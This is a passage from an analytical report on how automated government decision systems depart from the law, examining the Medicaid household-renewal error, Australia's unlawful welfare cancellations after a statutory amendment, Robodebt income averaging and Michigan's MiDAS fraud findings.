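The mixed teams made the law on undue hardship stricter, which the programmers working without law students mostly did not do. Half of the mixed teams used only the *Brunner* test, although some courts apply the more lenient one. Many of the law students replaced *Brunner*'s "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, about $30,000 a year for a household of four in the paper's example, but judges have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. One tool asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, even though courts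 have allowed debtors a small amount of recreation, such as a television or a pet.

The law students believed that computers need sharp categories, and they chose strict readings to get them. That explains why they wanted a number but not why they chose a low one, since a threshold of twice the poverty line would have been just as easy to program. The poverty line was an official figure that was ready to use, and the stricter court test was also the more specific one. If convenient definitions tend to be narrow, programmers could tighten a policy without intending to. Escher and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further research, since they studied only one vague phrase in one statute.

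Even so, 16 of the 19 programmers said immediately after the task that they would put their tool on a public website that gives legal advice, as did four of the six law students. The researchers then described an overloaded court where clerks without legal training would record the tool's output as the official outcome. Fifteen programmers would still allow their tool to be used this way, but none of the law students would. Two programmers who had discussed the law at length with their partners refused, one of whom was on the mixed team with the correct tool.

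The 87% is a poor estimate of the error rate in government software, because the student teams worked under conditions unlike those of a large project. They had at most five hours, and all finished within four and a half. Nobody required them to analyse requirements formally or write tests for each part of the program. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to legal hackathons and small non-profit organisations, and warn against applying the results to well-funded companies that have refined a product for decades.

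The experiment is better evidence of how errors arise. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of work and saved a copy of each program every 30 seconds, so they could trace a misunderstanding from a conversation into the code. Investigators of a deployed system usually have to infer, years later, how a mistake got in. More time and staff would give a real project more chances to catch the same mistakes, if someone checks the finished program against the law.

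### Errors in deployed systems

The Colorado Benefits Management System contained a condition with no legal source. It asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in neither the law nor the supporting administrative materials. Escher and colleagues take the example from Danielle Citron's law review article *Technological Due Process* (2008). They also cite Citron's observation that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to bid lower.

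An auditor who checks that each condition in the statute appears in the software would miss an added question like this one. To find it, the auditor has to ask for the legal source of every question in the program.

A much larger error affected Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which states run under federal rules. In 2023 the states began checking the eligibility of everyone enrolled, after largely suspending removals during the pandemic. Federal rules require a state to check the reliable data it already holds first, and to renew a person's coverage without asking for a form if the data show that the person still qualifies. The state must do this check for each individual, but many systems did it for the household as a whole.

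*Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, explains how people lost coverage. If the system could not renew everyone in a household automatically, the state sent renewal forms to the whole family. If the family did not return them, everyone lost coverage, including members whose eligibility the state could already confirm.

Most of these were children, because children qualify at higher incomes than adults. In most states the limit for adults is at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, according to *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023), a letter to the states from the federal regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Suppose a state's limit is 133% for adults and 200% for children, and a mother of two has an income at 150% of the poverty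 level. The state's data are enough to renew both children, but the mother must supply more information to show that she still qualifies. Under the household rule, all three lose coverage if she does not return the form.

The two rules differ in their logic. For a household of n people, let Eᵢ be true if the state's data show that person i qualifies.

Required rule: renew person i if Eᵢ

Programmed rule: renew person i if E₁ and E₂ and … and Eₙ

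The two rules give the same result for anyone who lives alone, and for any household in which the data confirm everyone's eligibility or no one's. They differ only when the data confirm some members of a household but not others. The programmed rule then denies automatic renewal to the confirmed members, whom the required rule would renew. It never automatically renews anyone whom the required rule would not, so all its errors disadvantage enrollees.

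The US Digital Service, a team of federal technologists, first found the defect while helping several states with their systems, according to its *Individual/household determinations*. The regulator, CMS, wrote to every state on 30 August 2023. On 21 September it announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage.

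Accounts differ on whether 29 or 30 states were at fault. *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*, from HFMA, an association of health finance managers, explains the difference by listing 29 states plus Washington, D.C. The figure of half a million people was an early estimate by the states. In July 2024, GAO (2024), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the regulator's figure of about 420,000 eligible people who had lost coverage.

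That figure counts only wrong outcomes. A child whose parent returned the form in time could keep her coverage even though the state had skipped the automatic renewal she was due, so the state probably made more process errors than the figure shows.

The effects varied widely between states. New York wrongly dropped about 70,000 people in three months, including about 41,000 children, according to PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people*. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that more than 100,000 people might have lost coverage, while in West Virginia the error affected fewer than 5,500 children. New York restored coverage for 12 months and had staff review individuals by hand until contractors could repair the software early the next year.

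It is unlikely that 29 states would make the same mistake independently. Shared contractors, or a common habit of filing records by household, could explain it. The requirement was not new. GAO found that the regulator had identified failures to follow federal renewal rules in almost every state, and that some of those rules were long-standing. GAO recommended that the regulator write down and carry out changes to its oversight of the states, and the regulator agreed.

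### Is clear law safer to program?

Many legal scholars accept that code distorts vague law but expect clear rules to translate well. Harry Surden's influential version of this view, the "variable determinacy thesis", holds that software can model a body of law if officials have so little leeway that their decisions are predictable. Personal income tax is a standard example. Some enthusiasts would program all law, while some critics think most law is unsuitable.

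The bankruptcy experiment suggests that clear law is not enough to ensure correct code, since 13 of 15 teams failed on the part of the statute that courts apply without dispute. The teams were inexperienced and in a hurry, which may explain their mistakes. That explanation is less convincing for Medicaid, where the states had professional systems and a settled requirement to assess individuals.

A better defence of the thesis is that the speed limit was never a clear rule for a program that issues tickets, because the law is clear about what counts as too fast but not about how many offences a minute of speeding contains. But this defence makes the thesis harder to use, because an agency needs to know which rules are clear before it commissions the software, and few people would have called a speed limit vague before 52 programmers tried to encode it. According to Robohub, Surden, who moderated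 the conference session on the experiment, gave TurboTax as another example there, saying that the tax program embodies many judgements that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

A different benefit of clear rules is that errors can be proved. The federal regulator could tell 29 states that they were wrong, count the people affected and require the states to restore those people's coverage, because the rule has one correct reading. Nobody could do the same for a tool that defines undue hardship by the poverty line. A lawyer could show that the tool is stricter than decided cases, but could not name the income threshold that would make it correct. When the law is vague, it is therefore safer to design the system to send the question to a person, as one of the mixed teams did.

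### When a language model writes the program

An agency can also give the statute to a language model and ask it to write the code. The result is still a fixed-rule program, and someone still has to choose the unit of decision, the period and the treatment of missing data. A model trained on large amounts of legal text may have learned the *Brunner* test, which would help with the programmers' main weakness. That knowledge would not help with an outline that omits what happens to a user with two debts, unless the model flags the gap instead of guessing.

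The measured error rate of such a program, whoever wrote it, depends heavily on the test cases. Suppose an agency tests the faulty Medicaid rule on 100 households. Seventy contain one person, 20 contain several people whose data all give the same answer, and 10 contain people whose data give different answers. The program gets only those last 10 wrong, so it scores 90%. If the agency had tested only people living alone, the program would have scored 100%.

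## What happens when the law changes and the system does not?

A program that matches the law when it goes live can depart from it years later if the law changes and the program is not updated. This happened in the Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia's largely automated, fixed-rule system for penalising job seekers. On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed one word in the section on cancelling payments, but the system kept cancelling payments under the old wording for the next 27 months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found those cancellations unlawful. A second Ombudsman report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 of them, affecting 964 people.

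### From "must" to "may"

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the framework's policy and runs its computer system. Outsourced employment service providers deal with most job seekers and record a demerit when someone misses a duty without a valid reason. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone". A first failure there costs one week's payment, and a second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, so the person receives nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

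Before each penalty, a Services Australia officer investigated the job seeker's failure to meet a requirement and decided whether they had a reasonable excuse. Between April 2022 and July 2024, officers rejected 27% of the 18,170 failures they investigated, most often because of a medical condition or confusion about the requirement. If an officer found no excuse and recorded the failure, the computer applied the penalty.

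That sequence fitted section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 before the amendment. Under that version, the Secretary of the department "must" impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. The amendment replaced "must" with "may", so officers acting for the Secretary also had to judge whether cancellation was the right response. Let P mean that the person has persistently failed, E that they have a reasonable excuse, and J that an officer has judged cancellation appropriate.

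Old rule: cancel if P and not E

New rule: cancel only if P and not E and J

The program kept applying the old rule. Recording a failure triggered the cancellation, so an officer who found that there was no excuse could not record the failure and still decide against cancelling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officers also did not consider whether to cancel once they had found no excuse.

This was drift, because the departure began when the policy changed. The system had also had a wider fault since its launch in 2018. Deloitte found that it had never provided for the active decisions that several sections require. Learned systems can drift in the same way. A prompt telling a language model to cancel whenever there is no excuse would have gone out of date on the same day as the program. A statistical model trained on earlier decisions would have learned from cases in which nobody had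 asked the new question.

### An assurance that nothing would change

The government's explanatory memorandum, the document that accompanies a bill through Parliament, said the change would let officials withhold a penalty that had no practical effect or was not an appropriate response. It gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. The memorandum also said the department did not expect its processes to change, so it could be read as supporting either a broad new discretion or no change in practice.

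DEWR chose to carry on as before. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2025 that the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice", because officers already restored a cancelled payment if they accepted an excuse soon afterwards. Nobody in the department analysed what the amendment meant for automated cancellations. Policy staff assumed that the legal staff understood how the automation worked, while legal staff assumed that the policy staff understood what the new words implied. The legal staff later said that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

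Services Australia came closest to catching the problem. In April 2021 DEWR sent it a draft of the bill, explaining that "may" would add flexibility and that it did not want to change any processes at that stage. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the two agencies met on 27 April, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts, and that they could reassess if any emerged. The Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia had asked further questions or of how it had satisfied itself about the change. The bill went to Parliament a month after the meeting.

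These emails point to a mistake more than to the deliberate bureaucratic drift that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described. The department had not set out to defy Parliament, since it had instructed the drafters itself and believed that the new words described what it already did.

Other agencies had little chance of correcting that belief. DEWR said it had consulted widely, including with the Attorney-General's Department, but gave the Ombudsman no evidence of this. Officials at other agencies who read the bill would not have known that a computer cancelled the payments unless DEWR told them.

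Parliament knew that automation carried risks, because welfare groups had raised them during its inquiry into the bill. The same Act therefore required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules for digital employment services, including rules on natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. By August 2025 the Secretary still had not made one. DEWR had worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, then decided to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions following the royal commission into Robodebt, the earlier welfare debt scheme. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later.

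### Checks that shared the assumption

Before each software release, DEWR tested whether the code and workflows matched the business rules. Those rules had not changed, so the program would have passed. Because the tests were tied to software releases, a change in the law alone would not have triggered one. The Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to start testing from the legislation, to test again whenever they modify a system, and to monitor its decisions throughout its life. Monitoring could have caught the error at any time after April 2022. A test against the legislation could also have caught it when DEWR modified the system to fix other defects in August 2023 and in 2024.

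A more promising quality check at Services Australia tested whether legislation supported the agency's decisions. But the agency's staff believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. A reviewer who shared that belief would have thought a cancellation correct if staff had first carefully found that the customer had no excuse. Another Services Australia team investigated cases in which customers had suffered serious harm, but it looked for signs of poor administration and would probably have missed the error for the same reason. The agreement between the two agencies required Services Australia only to send DEWR case studies on request.

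Natalie James, then Secretary of DEWR, said in the *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) that the department's regular assurance program tested whether the computer system met legislative requirements. The Ombudsman could not confirm from DEWR's evidence that its pre-release tests checked this. The assurance program did uncover other faults, including the defects that kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long. According to the Ombudsman's timeline, IT staff identified the first of those defects in April 2020, but the department did not recognise its effect on payments until July 2023. DEWR explained that it had mischaracterised the problem in 2020, when the pandemic had paused job seekers' obligations.

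### Ten months from warning to pause

None of these checks found the unlawful cancellations. External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else.

| Date | Event | Months since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | External lawyers raise the problem | 17 |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice | 23 |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations | 27 |
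| 27 November 2024 | DEWR officials brief the Ombudsman | 32 |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells the Senate | 35 |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting the people affected | 38 |

DEWR took almost six weeks to make a formal request for advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped cancelling payments in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but concluded that the draft advice of March 2024 gave it enough reason to stop. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the consequences if the cancellations proved unlawful. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning.

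James told the Senate that the problem "became clear" in July 2024 and that the department stopped the cancellations immediately. That is accurate only if measured from when the department reached a firm conclusion, and it leaves out the ten months before.

The pause was itself a change of policy, and parts of the system were slow to follow it. DEWR had to hold back the cancellations manually. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was apparently still sending letters warning people that they might lose their payment after their next failure. DEWR's guidelines for providers did not mention the pauses until June. A separate pause in September 2024 covered cancellations under section 42AM, for people who do not "reconnect" with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The system cancelled another 45 people's payments under that section after the pause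 began. Deloitte's first urgent recommendation was to stop DEWR's system from sending cancellations to Services Australia's computers when the Secretary had paused them.

The figure of 964 people also covers only cancellations. Section 42AF(2) governs reductions too, and the new "may" applied to both penalties, yet DEWR did not pause reductions until 6 March 2025. Services Australia upheld roughly 13,300 failures between April 2022 and July 2024, of which 985 led to cancellation under this section. Most of the others presumably led to reductions. When DEWR announced the March pauses, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) said that the failures that prompted them affected more than 10,000 people. The Ombudsman found only the cancellations unlawful and made no such finding about reductions.

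### Would the missing judgement have mattered?

The process gap for these cancellations was 100%, because no officer made the required judgement in any of them. The outcome gap is harder to establish, but DEWR's compensation review gives a rough estimate. DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had exercised the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, or 68%.

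The true share could be higher, because DEWR gave no compensation when it lacked information. It approved 603 people from its own records and asked the other 361 for more information. Only 54 replied, of whom 37 succeeded, and DEWR approved 11 more people after checking its records again. Some of those who did not reply may also have had a good case. The share could also be lower, because officials reviewing an acknowledged error years later may be more generous than an officer would have been at the time. Even so, the department's review suggests that the missing step would have changed the result for most people.

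First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but on average only 16% of people using the provider-led service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Skipping the judgement may not have caused this disparity, which could have arisen earlier, when providers gave out demerits. Almost a quarter of the people who lost their payments had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading, that an officer might have weighed.

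The Ombudsman found the compensation process unfair. People had to find information from three years earlier to prove that an unlawful decision had harmed them. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when their payment had stopped or why. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. By December 2025, 604 people had received an average of A$1,445, close to four weeks of the basic payment. None of them had applied for more, perhaps because they had no further losses or did not want to begin a second claim.

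### A very low error rate

Deloitte's 2025 review could not give assurance that the framework operated in line with the law. Its findings also help explain why a change in the law was hard to implement in the program. Programmers had responded to years of legislative and policy changes with hard-coded fixes that bypassed the part of the system designed to hold its rules. This left thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code and no record of where each rule was applied. The department also had no dedicated budget for maintaining the system.

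Deloitte nevertheless argued against suspending the whole framework, partly because the "detected error rate" was below 0.01%, compared with 5–6.5% for people processing data by hand. It compared the 1,326 people harmed by known IT defects over five years with the system's caseload of more than 640,000 a month. Over five years, that is about 38 million monthly cases, which gives an error rate of about 0.003%. Dividing the 1,326 people by a single month's caseload instead gives 0.2%.

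Neither figure includes the 964 people whose payments the system cancelled without the required judgement, because Deloitte counted only the defects. Most of the cases in the denominator also involved no penalty. The comparison with human error is weak because it relies largely on research into spreadsheet errors.

James gave a different reason for keeping the framework running. According to InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts*, she told a Senate hearing that she could not refuse to make decisions the Act required of her.

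After errors emerged in the references of its report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. An academic quoted in the press article *Deloitte AI report* (2025) said that nobody could trust the recommendations anymore, while the department maintained that the substance had not changed. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department for failing to follow its own review procedures. The finding that the system left no room for discretion doesn't depend on Deloitte, because the Ombudsman reached the same conclusion about cancellations using evidence from DEWR and Services Australia. Deloitte's account of the tangled code has less independent support.

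### Resumption in late 2026

In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million to repair the system, most of it for human decision-makers (The Point, *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report*, 2026). The repair took most of the following year. Simon Duggan, James's successor as Secretary, told senators that the work required substantial changes to software, procedures and staff training (Garbutt-Young, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*).

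| Power | Paused | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Expected to resume in early 2027 |
| Cancel for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancel after losing a job through one's own behaviour | 5 March 2025 | Expected to resume in early 2027 |
| Reduce for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Expected to resume in early 2027 |

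DEWR also resumed suspending payments to people who refuse suitable work, although it still can't cancel payments for that reason. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026) linked the return of the remaining powers to a government commitment that humans would take part in key decisions and exercise discretion where the law requires it. For the first two powers restored, he promised software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and further safeguards.

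DEWR now uses its data to identify people who are likely to qualify for compensation, and in October 2026 it began inviting them, in batches, to claim. They still have to apply, but they can claim for non-financial losses as well as lost income, which addresses one of the Ombudsman's criticisms. In September, more than four years after Parliament required a Digital Protections Framework, DEWR consulted the public on a draft. It is considering the responses.

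Five welfare and legal groups on the department's reference group opposed the resumption. They argued in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), that DEWR had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They also objected that callers routinely waited more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. The head of ACOSS, one of the five, added that the digital protections were not yet in place. The groups want the government to abolish the framework. Their first objection has some weight because DEWR says it is still testing and mapping the decisions that affect payments, although that work also covers powers that remain paused.

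One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that the department unlawfully cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people, over 300 times the official figure for section 42AF(2). The two numbers cover different powers. The Ombudsman's second report linked the larger estimate to concerns about the reconnection rule but did not decide whether those cancellations were lawful. The volume is plausible, since the groups say the rules now returning led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year, but the estimate also depends on whether each cancellation was unlawful.

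The groups also pointed out that automatic suspensions had continued throughout. Providers issued almost 1.4 million in 2023–24, and ACOSS (2025) later counted a million in a year. DEWR says it restores the payment before the person's next payday in 90% of cases. But suspensions take effect immediately for people in the Penalty Zone, while other job seekers have five working days to respond. The Ombudsman called the immediate suspensions unfair, partly because officers later rejected more than a quarter of the Penalty Zone failures they investigated.

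### Whose job was it to check?

The policy staff, the legal staff and Services Australia could each have noticed what "may" meant for the program. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing an error. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If the second and third accept the first reviewer's conclusion, the chance is still 20%. The Australian reviewers were closer to the second case, because each relied on what they thought somebody else understood.

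The misunderstanding began between two teams within DEWR, rather than between DEWR and Services Australia. Services Australia asked the one pointed question about the wording. It needed an answer from someone who had compared the new section with the program, but received one about what DEWR intended. Merging the two agencies would have left the original confusion in place and might have removed the question.

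The agencies have since agreed a protocol that sets out who does what when the law changes, and Duggan says it is now in use. Some responsibilities are still awkward to assign. The Ombudsman recommended that both agencies review the immediate suspensions, but Services Australia did not accept this, saying the policy belonged to DEWR. DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations "as they pertain to the department", according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

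A single case can't show how often amendments fail to reach the software. Programmers had modified this system repeatedly since 2018 to reflect new laws and policies, and neither the Ombudsman nor Deloitte counted how many of those changes were correct. The error came to light partly by luck, through lawyers working on another matter, so similar errors elsewhere may remain hidden. The case also can't show which cause mattered most, since any one of them might have been harmless without the others: the bill was rushed, the staff relied on one another's knowledge, the code was hard to change and the tests were based on the business rules.

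## How do proxies, scores and targets change a policy?

Australia's penalties for job seekers became unlawful when Parliament changed the law but the program stayed the same. A system can also depart from an unchanged law if it measures something other than what the law specifies, or if its owners tune it to a goal that is not in the law. Both happened in Robodebt, the scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used annual income records from 2015 to 2019 to calculate welfare debts. Robodebt used fixed rules, not a model learned from data, but people who choose a target for a learned model can make the same mistakes.

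### A year's income in place of a fortnight's

People on Australian income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment may fall if they earn above a threshold, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. The Social Security Act 1991 ties the payment to actual fortnightly income, so someone without work in March gets help in March even if they earned well in October. Employers gave the tax office only a total for each worker and the period it covered, which could be the whole financial year.

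DHS had compared the two sets of records for years. When there was a large discrepancy, an officer used to check the person's file, then contact the person, and if necessary ask the employer for exact pay records. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year.

Robodebt replaced most of that work with a letter and a calculation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The program compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared, and DHS asked the person to explain any difference. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the program spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and treated each share as income received in that fortnight. DHS then demanded repayment of any benefit the person would not have been entitled to on that averaged income, and could add a 10% penalty.

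Suppose a person earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and claims benefit in the other 13, with no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to all 26. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150, the calculation for each claimed fortnight is:

0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425

Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$5,525. The person declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

The next table applies the same simplified rule to four people who each earn A$26,000 in the year and claim benefit in 13 fortnights.

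| Earned in each claimed fortnight | Declared in each claimed fortnight | True overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$0 | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| A$500 | A$500 | A$0 | A$3,250 |
| A$500 | A$0 | A$2,275 | A$5,525 |
| A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |

Averaging is right only for the last person, who earned the same amount all year. The first and last people have the same annual total and the same declarations, so no calculation from those figures could have distinguished the honest claimant from the one who hid A$13,000 without payslips or bank records. The errors also tend to disadvantage the claimant, because people usually claim benefit when they are earning less than their average for the year.

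DHS knew before the launch that the proxy was poor. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the royal commission's findings on the scheme. That percentage counts differences of any size, so it does not show how much money was involved. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed the scheme's data for the commission, thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he first noticed the method in 2017, he recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

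Most of this was specification failure, since the program averaged incomes as its designers intended. The system also had execution failures. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice if an employer's name appeared in two versions.

### How a last resort became the usual method

Averaging income was sometimes lawful. Before Robodebt, officers did it occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income had been steady. DHS defended Robodebt by saying that it also averaged only as a "last resort", when people had not supplied better information.

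A last resort is used more often when the alternatives are harder to use. In DHS's 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them. The commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), lists reasons why so many people failed to prove their income. DHS wrote to addresses that were years old. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. People who logged on and confirmed that the annual total was correct also had their income averaged, without being warned that this would happen.

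By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system. A method once reserved for people with steady incomes had become the default for everyone. This was drift in how DHS used the method, although the program itself had departed from the Act since its first day.

Neither figure in the public argument about accuracy measured how often the debts were false. DHS reported that about 80% of its initial letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But the 20% were people who had managed to explain the discrepancy, and any false debts were among the 80%.

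### What the savings target required

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching income records. DHS planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years it examined, with gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed 43 years. The savings therefore depended on keeping staff out of the process. Without staff, the process could only use average income as the fortnightly figure for people who did not reply.

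The estimate also assumed that hundreds of thousands of debts from past years remained uncollected. The commission thought this unlikely because a discrepancy is not necessarily a debt and because officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years.

The Social Security Act sets no savings target. A government may properly set a target for recovering real overpayments, and such a target can be consistent with the law. The DHS target conflicted with the law because DHS could reach it only by counting debts it had not proved. When the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare law, raised this problem, DHS officials changed how they described the scheme but kept using the same method.

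| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at DSS advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation | In January 2015, DHS removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief to ministers |
| February 2015 | The final brief still noted that the scheme would need a change in the law | The budget proposal in March stated that no legislation was necessary |
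| March 2017 | A tribunal decided that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt | DHS did not appeal, and carried on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice was that averaging was not permissible | Neither department had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence | In November the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone, as it settled *Amato*, a Federal Court challenge |

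The commission concluded from the savings estimates that nobody closely involved could have believed the scheme had dropped averaging by March 2015. In February, DHS had promised ministers savings of A$1.2 billion from a scheme that relied on averaging. The March Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging, but it still projected savings of A$1.1 billion from the same 866,857 reviews.

Investigators could also examine motives, because they had the drafts and emails and could question the people who wrote them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It called both actions serious corrupt conduct, but found too little admissible evidence for a criminal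 case. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the royal commission had referred to it, including the minister, Scott Morrison, and the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell. The royal commission had criticised both of them and found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question about the legal position.

The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation could have ended Robodebt. DSS first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then provided it with a false explanation of why the advice no longer applied. The Ombudsman examined the business rules and reported that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". But he had learned those requirements largely from the two departments he was investigating, so he had nothing independent to check the rules against. Ministers cited his report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

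Tribunal members had an independent view of the law, and several set aside debts based on averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. DHS corrected the individual cases but otherwise ignored the reasoning, so the rulings had no effect on people who never appealed.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. These figures cover every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, including those of people who did owe something, so they don't show how many debts were false, which nobody has established. Robodebt also failed to save money. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind back, for a net loss of about A$565 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind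 such savings estimates and attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation.

### From mismatched records to fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar error. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS system, also a fixed-rule program, compared employers' records with claimants' reports and made fraud findings based on mismatches, sometimes without any staff involvement.

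Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. Suppose someone earns $650 a week for eight weeks, loses the job and claims benefit for the last five weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $5,200. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is $400 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $400 in each of the five weeks without work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed to this kind of averaging 72% of the findings the agency had reversed so far that year, all of them in cases with some staff involvement. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice.

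MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The article cites records obtained by the Detroit Free Press that pointed to a major fault in importing data as the cause. Penalties under state law were as high as 400%, the Associated Press (2017) reported, so a $1,000 overpayment could carry a $4,000 penalty.

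The best-known statistic about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from the first state review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review covered only some of the 53,633 flagged cases. Reviewers had examined 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full review, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gave lower figures.

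| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer-only cases | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer-only cases | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, cases the computer referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The two groups in the full review had a combined reversal rate of about 70%. Neither group includes the 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process.

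MiDAS treated an apparent overpayment as a proxy for fraud, but fraud requires intent, which wage records do not show. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed in the full review had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. MiDAS was wrong about fraud in 85% of the computer-only cases. It was wrong about overpayment in a smaller share of them, but the agency did not publish that figure.

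In the averaging cases, reviewers reversed the fraud findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers would not. Some of the people they cleared may therefore have worked while claiming benefits. But an agency that accuses someone of fraud has to prove it, so a finding made without weekly wages still departed from policy, even if the suspicion was right.

As in Australia, the agency wanted to operate with fewer staff. Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, found that introducing MiDAS led the agency to lay off roughly a third of the employees who dealt directly with the public. They write that MiDAS was based on a belief that a computer could handle fraud faster and more accurately than people.

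In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) objects to how often critics of government automation cite MiDAS. He calls MiDAS a "crude algorithm" and argues that revisiting old disasters teaches little about the many other tools agencies use, some of which make decisions fairer and more accurate. The case still shows how an overpayment became an accusation of fraud. A far more sophisticated model could make the same substitution if its designers gave it the wrong target.

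### The choices inside a learned model

The designers of a learned model choose a target for it to predict and past cases for it to learn from, rather than writing in a rule such as averaging. The agency then chooses a cut-off, the score above which it acts. Each of these choices affects who loses money, even though none of them looks like making policy.

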